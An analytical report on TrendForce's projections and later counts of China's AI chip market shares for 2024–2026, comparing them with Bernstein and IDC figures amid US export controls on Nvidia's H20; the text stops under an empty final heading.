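# TrendForce's projections of China's domestic AI chip share and Nvidia's decline in China, 2025 to 2026

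## AI chips, export controls and how market share is counted

Until 2022 Chinese companies trained and ran their artificial-intelligence (AI) models mostly on chips from Nvidia, an American designer. US export controls and a Chinese policy of buying domestic chips have since reduced that trade. TrendForce, a market-research firm based in Taipei, is one of several that have tried to measure the shift. In May 2025 it projected that foreign chips, chiefly from Nvidia and its American rival AMD, would fall from 63% of China's AI server market in 2024 to about 42% in 2025, with Chinese suppliers such as Huawei at 40%. These percentages depend on which chips TrendForce counts and how it classifies their makers.

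### Chips, servers and their buyers

An AI server is a data-centre computer that has special chips for the arithmetic of AI models as well as an ordinary processor. TrendForce defines the category broadly. *See Generative AI's Impact on the AI Server Market to 2025* (Kung, 2024), a set of slides by one of the firm's analysts, included servers for both training, which means building a model from data, and inference, which means running the finished model for its users.

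These special chips are called accelerators, or AI chips. The most common is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was originally designed to draw images but suits AI because it does many simple calculations at once. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a custom chip for a narrower range of work. Google has one, the TPU, and other large internet companies have followed, partly to depend less on Nvidia and control their costs. Kung's definition also includes the FPGA, a rarer chip that its owner can reconfigure after manufacture.

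The biggest buyers of AI chips are cloud providers, which TrendForce calls CSPs. They run large data centres and rent out the computing power or use it for their own services. In China the main ones are Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. Server brands such as Lenovo also buy chips and sell them in complete machines.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed close to the processor that supplies it with data much faster than ordinary memory can. It is made by the Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung and the American firm Micron. In Kung's list, Nvidia's dedicated training chips all use HBM, while its cheapest inference cards use graphics memory. Chinese chip designers have trouble getting HBM. In July 2025 TrendForce noted that many of their products still relied on HBM2e, an older generation, that they had bought earlier.

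### The Chinese chipmakers

Huawei, best known for telecoms equipment and phones, designs the Ascend series of AI chips. TrendForce's *Geopolitical Tensions Fuel a Wave of AI Chip Independence* (2025), the press release with the May projection, describes Ascend as a product for telecoms networks, city management systems and language model training, with fast-growing demand from China's internet companies. Cambricon, a Beijing company specialising in AI chips, sells the Siyuan series for cloud training and inference. It spent 2024 testing these chips with the large cloud providers, and TrendForce expected wider use in 2025. Hygon makes both server processors and accelerators.

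The internet companies also design their own chips. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, makes an inference chip, the Hanguang 800. In May 2025, Baidu's chip company, Kunlunxin, was producing its second-generation Kunlun chip in volume and developing a third, for training as well as inference. Tencent has an inference chip, Zixiao, but also uses ASICs from Enflame, a start-up it has invested in.

### Export controls before April 2025

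The United States has limited both the chips that China can buy and the chips that Chinese firms can make. Huawei lost access to some of the most powerful chips and to chipmaking machinery in 2019, and later rules extended the restrictions to the rest of the country. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, describes how restrictions keep the best chipmaking equipment out of Chinese factories and bar TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that Nvidia relies on, from producing advanced chips for mainland companies.

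In October 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export powerful accelerators to China. The rule applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 for the Chinese market that kept the same arithmetic speed but had slower links. In October 2023, the department dropped the test of link speed and set limits on processing performance, both in total and relative to the chip's area. The new limits covered the A800 and H800, so Nvidia designed the less powerful H20.

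The H20 calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has more memory, which the 2023 limits did not restrict. Kung's slides list 96 gigabytes of HBM for the H20 and 80 for the H100. That matters for inference, where a chip often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. TrendForce (2024) reported in September of that year that demand in China for servers with the H20 had risen significantly since the second quarter. Blablová and Rahman cite estimates that about one million Nvidia GPUs reached China legally in 2024, compared with a reported 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. They think smugglers probably also brought in tens of thousands of Nvidia's better chips.

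In December 2024 Washington also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). This hurt Chinese chip designers more than buyers of Nvidia's H20, which comes with its memory already mounted. Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a licence until April 2025.

Nvidia's share of the Chinese market before the export controls is uncertain. Jensen Huang, then its chief executive (Nvidia has since announced his resignation), told the Associated Press that "we had about 95% market share" before the controls, as quoted in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). Huang was describing his own company, and he gave no year or unit and did not define the market. He was also arguing at the time that Nvidia should be free to compete in China, and a high starting share makes the loss look larger. Blablová and Rahman put the earlier share at 90%, but their note cites only another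 remark by Huang, so it is hardly an independent check. The 32-point gap between Huang's 95% and TrendForce's 63% for 2024 is not a reliable measure of Nvidia's decline, because nothing shows that Huang and TrendForce were counting the same things.

### Where TrendForce's figures come from

TrendForce began in 2000 as DRAMeXchange, a trading platform and research service for memory chips, and now has more than 200 employees. According to TrendForce's *About Us*, its analysts collect first-hand data from server brands, contract manufacturers and component suppliers. They also examine fundamentals such as production capacity and manufacturing technology, and build models from all of this and secondary sources. The shares for China are therefore estimates from a survey of the supply chain, not audited sales, and the figures for a year still in progress are forecasts.

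TrendForce sells its detailed research. *NVIDIA and AMD Will Face Challenges in China's AI Server Market* (2025), an eight-page report, costs 2,000, presumably US dollars, and the *3Q24 AI Server Datasheet* (2024), a spreadsheet with estimates of chip shipments, costs $40,000. Non-buyers get a summary of a few paragraphs and sometimes a press release. The May 2025 summary gave the foreign share as 41.5%, which the press release ten days later rounded to "around 42%". Neither text includes the number of chips behind the percentage, a margin of error or a list of the products counted. Outsiders can therefore compare TrendForce's results with those of other firms but cannot recalculate them.

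The method probably works better for Nvidia than for Huawei. Nvidia's chips pass through TSMC, three memory makers and a handful of large server manufacturers, many of them Taiwanese, which are the kinds of companies TrendForce surveys. Part of Huawei's supply has come through routes that the participants had strong reasons to hide. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that after the controls took effect, TSMC produced more than two million Ascend 910B dies (the bare pieces of silicon inside a chip) for shell companies acting for Huawei.

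TrendForce also runs a news service that reports figures from other sources, so a percentage on its website is not always TrendForce's own. One article, for example, reports the brokerage Bernstein's forecast of Nvidia's share.

### Units, money and computing power

Market share depends on how chips are counted and which chips are included. In a hypothetical market, buyers purchase 50 foreign chips at $12,000 each and 50 domestic chips at $8,000 each, and a foreign chip has twice the computing power of a domestic one. The foreign share is 50% by units, 60% by spending ($600,000 out of $1 million) and 67% by computing power (100 out of 150, counting each domestic chip as 1). If buyers also purchase 25 simple domestic inference cards, foreign sales don't change, but the foreign share of all accelerators falls to 40% by units. The foreign share of "high-end" chips remains 50%.

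Real data show a similar effect. TrendForce's *Global AI Server Demand Surge Expected to Drive 2024 Market Value* (2024) put Nvidia's share at nearly 90% of AI servers with GPUs, but about 64% when servers with other kinds of AI chip were included. Kung's slides from the following month allow two more calculations for the same year.

| Base (worldwide, 2024 estimates) | Nvidia's share | Source |
|---|---|---|
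| AI servers with GPUs | nearly 90% | TrendForce |
| All AI servers | about 64% | TrendForce, Kung |
| High-end (training) AI chips | about 63% | calculated from Kung |
| All AI chips | about 49% | calculated from Kung |

The gap between 64% and 49% exists because servers differ in how many chips they hold. Nvidia's inference products were in 32% of all AI servers but made up only 13% of all AI chips. Shares measured by value would differ again. TrendForce estimates that AI servers made up 12% of all servers shipped in 2024 and 65% of their value.

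Computing power is the hardest of these to count, since a chip's theoretical performance can differ from its performance in use. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a theoretical speed of 752 trillion operations per second, which is 76% of the H100's 989 trillion. But Blablová and Rahman report that in tests by DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, it reached about 60% of the H100's performance. Neither figure accounts for memory or for the links between chips, so researchers must choose a measure of performance before they can add up computing power.

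TrendForce's shares for China are most likely shares of units, since its datasheet estimates shipments and its *Global Capex Rises as China Builds AI Autonomy* (2026) has a section on the distribution of "China's High-End AI Chip Shipments". It is less clear whether the 2025 projections already covered only high-end chips. In May 2025 TrendForce wrote of China's "AI server market", while its December release, *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025), concerned the "high-end AI chip market". The two labels may refer to the same market, because TrendForce uses such terms loosely. Its *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) switches between a high-end chip market and a high-end server market within a few lines. Other firms use their own categories, such as the "high-end cloud AI accelerators" counted in *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy*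 by DIGITIMES, another Taiwanese research firm.

The 63% foreign share for 2024 also depends on the base used. If Nvidia alone delivered a million chips and all foreign chips made up 63% of the market, Chinese companies must have supplied nearly 600,000, about three times Huawei's reported output of the 910B. Either the other Chinese designers together shipped about twice as many chips as Huawei, which is possible if simple inference chips count, or TrendForce used different volumes.

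### TrendForce's three groups

TrendForce divides China's AI chip market into three categories, which Deng (2026) explains most clearly in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*. Foreign chips, which TrendForce also calls "imported" or "externally purchased", come from Nvidia, AMD and other non-Chinese firms. Domestic suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, are Chinese companies that sell AI chips to others. In-house chips are the ASICs that Chinese internet companies such as Alibaba and Baidu design themselves.

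In TrendForce's May 2025 forecast, foreign chips had 42% of the market and domestic chips 40%, which leaves about 18% for in-house chips. Counting these with the domestic chips brings the Chinese share to about 58%, well ahead of the foreign share, although TrendForce described domestic chips as "nearly on par" with imports in its press release.

The categories of domestic suppliers and in-house chips can also overlap. In July 2024 TrendForce named Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu as companies expanding "their own ASIC AI solutions"; a year later it put Huawei at the head of the domestic suppliers. DIGITIMES ranks T-Head and Kunlunxin as competitors of Huawei and Cambricon. A T-Head chip that Alibaba sells to another company could reasonably go in either group, and TrendForce has published no rule for such cases. The all-Chinese share avoids this problem, so it is safer to compare across forecasts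 and firms.

All three groups are based on the company behind the chip, regardless of where its parts were made. An Ascend processor with a die from TSMC and memory from Korea counts as Chinese. The domestic share can therefore rise while China still depends on foreign factories, so it does not measure self-sufficiency, the ability to meet demand from domestic production.

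## April to July 2025, the H20 restriction and TrendForce's projections

### The licence requirement

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors filed on 15 April, describes the terms. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it reads data from its memory), its interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips) or a combination of the two. The 2023 limits had restricted processing performance but not bandwidth. The new rule also applied to Hong Kong and Macau and to companies elsewhere with a Chinese parent. The government said it was acting because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, and on 14 April it added that the requirement would stay in force indefinitely.

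AMD's equivalent chip, the MI308, fell under the same requirement. AMD said in its *Form 8-K* (2025) that it would apply for licences but might not get them, and warned of charges of up to about $800 million. In August, AMD (2025) reported a charge of about $800 million in its second-quarter results.

Nvidia first expected to write off up to $5.5 billion. In its results of 28 May, Nvidia (2025) reported a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold H20s and for supplies it had committed to buy. On Nvidia's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), finance chief Colette Kress said the charge was smaller than expected because the company had reused some materials. She also said that the H20 had no market outside China and that the government had allowed no grace period for selling existing stock.

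The lost sales, about $10.5 billion over two quarters, were larger than the charge. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s between late January and 9 April, about a tenth of its revenue for the quarter. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales in the next. Adding the charge to the lost sales would overstate the damage, because the written-off chips were meant for some of those sales.

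Huang told investors on the call that the rule had ended Nvidia's data-centre business in China for Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H100 and H20. Nvidia could not weaken the design any further to comply. He also called China a $50 billion market now effectively closed to American companies, although Kress had said the market would grow to that size.

### The May projections and their assumptions

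On 5 May, less than four weeks after the rule, TrendForce published the paid report that projected a foreign share of 41.5% for 2025, down from 63% in 2024. The 15 May press release rounded this to 42% and added the 40% projection for domestic suppliers. Neither the release nor the report's public summary gave a 2024 figure for domestic suppliers, so it is unclear how much TrendForce expected Huawei and Cambricon to gain. All Chinese chips together, including in-house ones, had 37% in 2024, so the domestic suppliers probably started well below that.

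The projection assumed that the H20 would stay restricted. TrendForce confirmed in July that the 42% took the export ban into account, according to 魏 (Wei), a reporter for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes. The assumption was reasonable in May, since Washington had called the rule indefinite and Nvidia had no substitute ready. But a licence requirement is easy to relax, because the government only has to start granting licences.

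Chinese customers still obtained foreign chips in 2025 despite the H20 restriction. They had stockpiled H20s before the rule took effect, according to The Standard's *Nvidia discloses more China risks but CEO praises Trump*, and those purchases counted towards 2025. In mid-July, the Chinese news agency Cailian found H20s still on sale at high prices, according to TrendForce's news article *NVIDIA H20 Sales Restart Sparks Buzz* (2025). One distributor quoted 1.25 million yuan for a version with 141 gigabytes of memory, almost the same as in early March.

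TrendForce also counted on government support for local chips. Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi (2025), in *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German research institute MERICS, found that China was pursuing self-reliance at every level of AI technology. Reva Goujon of the research firm Rhodium Group told CNBC that she did not expect Beijing to slow down even if Nvidia's chips came back (Newsio's copy of the CNBC article, *Nvidia's set to regain some China access*, 2025). Such policy mainly affects what companies want to buy, but in 2025 the harder problem was making enough chips.

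TrendForce's projections were weakest on whether Huawei and Cambricon could deliver. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that in June Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, most of them for China. Kessler was answering lawmakers who feared that China was gaining ground, so a low number suited his case, but he also warned them against a false sense of security. Blablová and Rahman cite a reported target of 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips, twice as many. They add that China's domestic supply was spread among many AI developers and tended to have a high defect rate. For Cambricon, TrendForce could cite only the completed tests with cloud providers and had no public production figure.

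The last assumption was growth in the cloud providers' own chips. TrendForce expected Baidu, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to invest more in them, and it listed their products but published no volumes. These companies still needed a factory to make the chips they designed, and the ban on advanced production at TSMC applied to them too.

### The missing 18%

The remaining 18% in the May projection is probably the share of in-house chips. The title of the paid report refers separately to "Domestic and In-House AI Chips", and TrendForce discusses the cloud providers' designs separately from Huawei and Cambricon in the press release. A summary published the same day, *China's AI Server Market to See Rise in Local Chip Share* (2025), attributes the 40% to "local chip suppliers", a phrase that fits companies selling chips better than companies making them for their own use.

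TrendForce did not publish a figure for in-house chips in May, so treating the 18% as their share is an inference. The 18% could include chips its analysts could not classify. Some of Baidu's chips also go to outside customers. Axios' *What to know about Nvidia's Chinese competitors* (2025) mentions about $139 million in business from the state-owned operator China Mobile for the Kunlun chip. But if the inference is right, TrendForce expected the all-Chinese share to rise from 37% to 58%. Comparing the 37% with the 40% for domestic suppliers alone would make the expected gain look like only three percentage points.

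### What a higher share implies about output

The Chinese share could rise from 37% to 58% without any increase in Chinese chip production, because it also rises when foreign supply falls. Suppose that Chinese buyers received 100 chips in 2024, 63 foreign and 37 Chinese. If Chinese supply stayed at 37 chips and foreign supply fell to about 27, the foreign share would fall to 42% and the Chinese share would rise to 58%.

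If the market stays at 100 chips, Chinese supply has to rise to 58, an increase of 57%. If the market grows, supply has to rise by more. In July, TrendForce forecast in *Geopolitical Tensions and US Export Restrictions Slightly Temper AI Server Shipment Growth* that worldwide AI server shipments would grow by 24.3% in 2025. The last row of the table applies that rate to China as an illustration. Growth in China was probably slower, because TrendForce had lowered its global forecast partly due to the restrictions on China.

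| Case | Chinese chips | Foreign chips | Total | Change in Chinese supply | Change in foreign supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 37 | 63 | 100 | | |
| 2025, Chinese supply flat | 37 | 27 | 64 | 0% | −57% |
| 2025, market flat | 58 | 42 | 100 | +57% | −33% |
| 2025, market up 24.3% | 72 | 52 | 124 | +95% | −17% |

The foreign share is 42% in all three cases for 2025. The estimates of Huawei's production span almost the same range. Huawei reportedly produced 200,000 chips in 2024, so Kessler's figure implied no growth, while the reported target implied that output would double. TrendForce's percentage is compatible with either figure.

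Lin, Rasgon and Zhu (2025), in *China AI*, a report of 17 July for the brokerage Bernstein, estimated the same effect in dollars. Before the April rule, they had expected Chinese demand for AI chips of $39.5 billion in 2025, with domestic vendors supplying 37%, or about $14.6 billion. They estimated that the rule would cut H20 sales by $16.8 billion but add only $1.5 billion to domestic vendors' sales. Most of the demand that the H20 would have met would go unmet, leaving a shortage of $12.6 billion. On these figures, domestic vendors would supply about $16.1 billion of the $26.9 billion actually sold, so their share would rise from 37% to 60% while their sales grew by only about 10%.

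The shortage kept domestic vendors from gaining much. Chinese buyers who could not get an H20 often could not get an Ascend either. Bernstein thought the main bottlenecks in 2025 were probably factory capacity and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory.

### The July revision

In mid-July the US government changed course. Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again, that the government had assured it of licences, and that it hoped to start deliveries soon. AMD also expected approval for the MI308. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, argued that the United States should not hand Huawei the whole Chinese market when Nvidia could compete for a large part of it with a weaker chip. Neowin's *Nvidia may lose more market share in China if export restrictions persist* quotes his remarks.

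TrendForce raised its projection of the foreign share for 2025 from 42% to 49% within a day or two, in its 16 July press release, *H20 Export Approval Reignites Demand Momentum* (2025). It wrote that the government was "likely" to lift the restriction, and it based the higher share on the possibility that Nvidia would push to meet its original shipment targets for the year. The contents list of the paid report from the day before, *NVIDIA H20 & RTX PRO Drive China's AI Chip Market* (2025), gives 49% only as an upper figure, with the share rebounding to "as much as 49%" if the ban is lifted.

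TrendForce expected the large cloud providers to prefer the H20 for their own data centres. It argued that Huawei's ecosystem (the software, systems and suppliers around a chip) was not yet mature enough for its products to replace Nvidia's. It also cited the H20's memory, which Nvidia had upgraded from HBM3 to the newer, higher-capacity HBM3e in early 2025, while many Chinese chips still used HBM2e. TrendForce did not expect significant improvements in China's own chips and supply chain until after 2026.

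Huawei's older 910B had more than double the H20's total processing performance, according to Axios, which cites press reports on Bernstein's research. This supports TrendForce's emphasis on memory and ecosystem, rather than raw speed, as the H20's advantages.

If Chinese supply stayed at TrendForce's May projection, a foreign share of 49% would require about a third more foreign chips. In the flat market of 100 chips, foreign supply would rise from 42 to about 56 while Chinese supply stayed at 58. The percentage increase is the same in the other two cases because it depends only on the two foreign shares, 42% and 49%.

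Nvidia seemed to have enough chips for that. TrendForce's news article *NVIDIA Reportedly Adds 300K H20 Orders on China Demand Surge* (2025) relays a Reuters report that Nvidia had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock and had ordered 300,000 more from TSMC. If about one million foreign chips reached China in 2024, a third more than the May projection would be between 140,000 and 270,000 chips, depending on the case. This check is rough because TrendForce's own volumes are unknown, but it agrees with the firm's next paid report, *2025 China Market* (2025), dated 22 July. TrendForce found no significant additional orders at that point and expected finished and half-finished stock to provide most of the supply. TSMC's full factories would become a problem only if Nvidia wanted many more chips.

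TrendForce's 49% figure covers "foreign AI chips (mainly from NVIDIA and AMD)", so Nvidia's own share, which TrendForce did not publish, must have been lower.

Combining the 49% with TrendForce's May figure of 40% for domestic suppliers is also wrong, because the two figures belong to different scenarios and TrendForce did not repeat the 40% in July. Together they would leave 11% for in-house chips, as if the H20 had displaced only those chips. If the H20's return reduced the shares of both Chinese groups in proportion, domestic suppliers would have about 35% and in-house chips about 16%. The combined Chinese share would be 51%, still a majority.

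### Bernstein's forecast

According to Newsio, Bernstein also expected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025. With the H20 back on sale, Lin and colleagues expected a total supply of $37 billion. Subtracting $16.1 billion for domestic vendors and about $1 billion for AMD leaves about $19.9 billion for Nvidia, or 54%. Bernstein's percentage is therefore a share of spending that includes the return of the H20, so the comparable TrendForce figure is 49%, not the 42% from May.

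Bernstein's 2025 forecasts for Nvidia and AMD add up to a foreign share of about 56%, seven points above TrendForce's. Bernstein's 2024 share for Nvidia alone was also higher than TrendForce's for all foreign suppliers. The gap may exist because Bernstein measured share by value, while TrendForce probably counted units. The two firms expected similar declines, with Bernstein forecasting a drop of 12 points for Nvidia and TrendForce a drop of 14 points for all foreign chips.

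The two firms seem to have disagreed more about the effect of the April rule. TrendForce based its 49% on Nvidia reaching its original targets. If that was roughly what TrendForce would have forecast without any restriction, then 14 of the 21 points that the foreign share lost in its May projection had little to do with the H20. Before the rule, Bernstein had forecast that foreign suppliers would hold 63% of the market in 2025, so the rule accounted for most of the decline it later expected. Bernstein also doubted that Nvidia could fully recover with only about four months left for production and sales. It assumed that Nvidia would regain $10.5 billion of the $16.8 billion in lost H20 sales and make another $2.8 billion from a new, cheaper chip, the B30. It expected the main buyers to again be ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu, which had accounted for more than 80% of H20 demand in 2024.

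Bernstein projected that the "localization ratio", domestic vendors' share of the market, would rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% by 2027. Its figures for 2025 imply about 44%. It expected the rest of the increase to come from better Chinese chips and more domestic factories using 7-nanometre technology, an older process than TSMC's best. Bernstein thought the shortage could be over by 2027 and vendors might have to lower their prices. It also called the 55% "self-sufficiency", which a share of sales does not measure.

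This forecast assumed that the broader US restrictions would remain largely unchanged. Bernstein thought Chinese vendors were doing well because they did not have to compete with the most advanced foreign chips. Rhodium Group thought Washington might move to a "sliding scale", allowing better American chips into China as Huawei's improved.

TrendForce and Bernstein expected the large Chinese companies to buy the H20 eagerly once Washington let them. On 31 July, two weeks after TrendForce's revision, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip contained a "backdoor" that would let someone in the United States access or control it. Nvidia denied that it did.

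## August 2025 to mid-2026, the H20's failed return and the counts for 2025

### Licences without orders

TrendForce's July projection of a 49% foreign share depended on Nvidia selling large numbers of H20s in the second half of 2025. Washington granted the first licences in August, but almost no sales followed. On Nvidia's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) of 27 August, Kress said some Chinese customers had received licences but Nvidia had not yet shipped any H20s under them. (The call covered the quarter to July 2025, as Nvidia's fiscal year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar.) Fortune (2025) reported that the quarter's revenue included no H20 sales to China. Nvidia did sell some of its H20 stock outside China, which brought a benefit of $180 million, although Kress had said in May that the chip had no market there.

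The American terms were also unsettled. In August the Trump administration announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if they gave the government 15% of the proceeds. Officials told Nvidia that they expected this payment but published no regulation requiring it. In a filing that Fortune (2025) quotes, Nvidia warned that a government request for a share of its revenue could expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that did not have to pay. The company left the H20 out of its forecast for the next quarter. According to AlphaStreet's transcript of the call, Kress thought Nvidia could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in that quarter if the geopolitical problems eased.

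China's government was meanwhile discouraging purchases. After the internet regulator questioned Nvidia about backdoors, Chinese companies were told to stop ordering its chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* links these instructions to an interview in which the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, talked about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, notes that China restricted H20 imports after the United States lifted its own restrictions.

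Kress said on Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) of 19 November that H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to late October. She said large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a price of $10,000 to $13,000 per chip for 2025, so $50 million would buy 3,800 to 5,000 H20s. TrendForce's 49% would have required at least 140,000 more foreign chips than its May projection. Bernstein had expected Nvidia to regain $10.5 billion of H20 sales. For the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia again assumed no revenue from data-centre processors in China.

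Nvidia reportedly had 600,000 to 700,000 H20s in stock in July, so supply was not the obstacle. The unresolved 15% payment may have delayed some deliveries, and only some customers had licences. But those customers ordered very little, so Chinese policy probably did more than American policy to keep the H20 out after August. The United States still barred Nvidia's better chips, which Chinese customers might have been more willing to buy.

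### Huang's "zero"

Huang went further than his finance chief. At an event held by the trading firm Citadel Securities on 6 October, he said Nvidia was "100% out of China" and that its market share had gone from 95% to zero. Caixin's *U.S. Export Ban Wipes Out Nvidia’s China Market, CEO Says* (2025) reports that he blamed US export controls and called the policy a mistake. Ma (2025), in *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*, quotes him as saying he could not imagine any policymaker thinking the result was a good idea. Both the 95% and the zero suited his argument for letting Nvidia compete in China.

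The statement was roughly true of new, official sales of data-centre chips that autumn, though it was rounded down, since Nvidia sold its $50 million of H20s in the same quarter. It did not describe Nvidia's share for all of 2025, which includes the H20s sold before the April restriction. It also left out chips smuggled into China. According to Quartz's *Nvidia has been basically wiped out in China*, Huang added that all of Nvidia's forecasts assumed zero for China and that any sales would be a bonus. That assumption is compatible with Nvidia having a large share for the full year.

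### State-funded data centres

In early November Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese government had told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only domestic AI chips. According to Free Malaysia Today's copy of the story, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres* (2025), regulators had ordered projects less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips already installed or cancel plans to buy them. Regulators would decide case by case on projects further along, according to investingLive (2025).

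The guidance went beyond the earlier pressure on individual purchases, but it came too late to change the 2025 shares much, because a chip that a data centre buys in spring and removes in November still counts as shipped. The reported rule applied only to data centres with state funding, so it did not directly cover those that Alibaba or ByteDance paid for themselves. Its main effect would be on orders for 2026.

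### Three counts of 2025

The market-research firm IDC produced the most detailed count. Pan and Chen (2026) of Reuters, who saw its report, wrote on 1 April that Nvidia, AMD and Chinese firms had shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025. Nvidia shipped around 2.2 million (55%), Chinese firms 1.65 million (41%) and AMD about 160,000 (4%). Khaleej Times carried the same story as *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026), which lists the largest Chinese vendors as Huawei with about 812,000 cards, Alibaba's T-Head with 265,000, and Cambricon and Baidu's Kunlunxin with about 116,000 each.

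At a conference in Shenzhen in June 2026, TrendForce put the foreign share for 2025 at 34%, domestic suppliers at 46% and in-house chips at 20%, Deng reported. By this count, TrendForce's July projection of 49% for foreign chips was 15 points too high, and its May projection of 42% was 8 points too high. The May projection came closer because it assumed that the H20 would stay restricted, which is nearly what happened, though for a different reason. TrendForce has not said whether this count used the same definitions as its projections.

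Bernstein also lowered its estimate and now puts Nvidia's 2025 market share at about 40%, down from 66% in 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. MarketScale's *Nvidia's China AI chip share is forecast to collapse* describes Nvidia and Huawei as about level in 2025. In December 2025, TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025) still gave Bernstein's earlier estimate of 54%. The new estimate is close to what Bernstein's July model implied if the H20 did not return, with domestic vendors taking 60% of sales and Nvidia and AMD together taking 40%.

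Some reports confuse these sources. The Tom's Hardware article that cites Bernstein's 40% figure also prints a table of 2025 shipments labelled "data by TrendForce", but the numbers are IDC's, including Huawei's 812,000 and Nvidia's 55%. An earlier Tom's Hardware article on the IDC count had credited them correctly. TrendForce sells a report, *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026), that includes a table of Chinese market shares for 2025. If that table reprints IDC's data, that could explain the label. Nvidia's 55% is very unlikely to be TrendForce's own estimate, since the firm gave all foreign suppliers a combined 34%.

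### A misleading match

In May 2025 TrendForce projected a 40% share for domestic suppliers, and IDC later counted 41% for Chinese firms. IDC's figure, unlike TrendForce's, includes T-Head and Kunlunxin, which make what TrendForce calls in-house chips. Those two shipped 381,000 cards, and the other Chinese firms shipped about 1.27 million, or 32% of the market IDC counted.

| Group | TrendForce, May 2025 projection | TrendForce, June 2026 count | IDC, April 2026 count |
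|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips | 42% | 34% | 59% |
| Domestic suppliers | 40% | 46% | about 32% |
| In-house chips | about 18% (inferred) | 20% | about 9.5% |
| All-Chinese share | 58% | 66% | 41% |

The split of IDC's Chinese cards is approximate, because the two groups overlap and IDC's "other" vendors may include more in-house chips. TrendForce's count of the all-Chinese share is 25 points above IDC's. Taking the 41% as confirmation of TrendForce's projection would also mean accepting a foreign share of 59%, 17 points above the projected share.

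### Where the two counts part

Neither firm has publicly explained the 25-point gap. If Chinese firms shipped 1.65 million cards, as IDC counted, TrendForce's 66% share implies a total market of 2.5 million cards, with foreign firms supplying 850,000. IDC counted 2.36 million foreign cards. If that number is right, Chinese firms would have had to ship almost 4.6 million cards to reach 66%, nearly three times IDC's count.

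Other estimates support IDC's numbers for Chinese chips. Epoch AI cites a projection by the research firm SemiAnalysis of about 805,000 Huawei chips for 2025, close to IDC's 812,000, and one by Bernstein of 700,000. Kessler's 200,000 is far lower, and Epoch AI suggests that it may cover only chips made entirely within China. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates total sales to date at 470,000 chips for T-Head, 200,000 for Kunlunxin and 170,000 for Cambricon. IDC's figures for 2025 alone fit within these totals. The disagreement is therefore probably over some 1.5 million foreign cards.

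IDC's figures for foreign chips are much harder to match with known sales. Nvidia's $4.6 billion of H20 sales in early 2025 comes to between 350,000 and 460,000 chips at Epoch AI's prices. ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s from early 2024 until April 2025. Analysts put the 2024 total at about 1 million, which leaves roughly 500,000 for 2025. IDC's count of 2.2 million Nvidia cards is more than four times that. Its count of 160,000 AMD cards is about five times ChinaTalk's figure of 32,500 MI308Xs for all of China's purchases to date.

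### Which products count

The most likely explanation is that IDC counts many cheaper cards. Besides the H20, Nvidia sells cards with ordinary graphics memory that can run AI models in a server, and some AI developers use its gaming GPUs. Epoch AI leaves gaming GPUs out of its totals and counts sales of the L40, a lower-grade data-centre card, as zero. IDC's reported category, "AI accelerator cards", could include such products. At H20 prices, 2.2 million cards would have cost between $22 billion and $29 billion, more than the $19.9 billion that Bernstein had expected Nvidia to earn in China even with the H20 back on sale. Either the average card was much cheaper than an H20, or many were not official sales for 2025.

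TrendForce also separates high-end chips from mid-range ones, for example in *Strong Demand from CSPs and Sovereign Cloud to Drive Over 20% Growth* (2025). If its 34% share covers only high-end chips, it leaves out most of the cheap Nvidia cards, but it also leaves out some Chinese inference cards, which would partly offset the effect on the foreign share. Deng's article, however, describes it as a share of the whole AI server market, and the contents list of TrendForce's *AI Server Industry Analysis-3Q25* (2025) shows that the firm also tracks shipments of mid- and low-range chips. In August 2026 TrendForce published a share explicitly for high-end chips, so the June figures may have had a wider base.

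### Units and money

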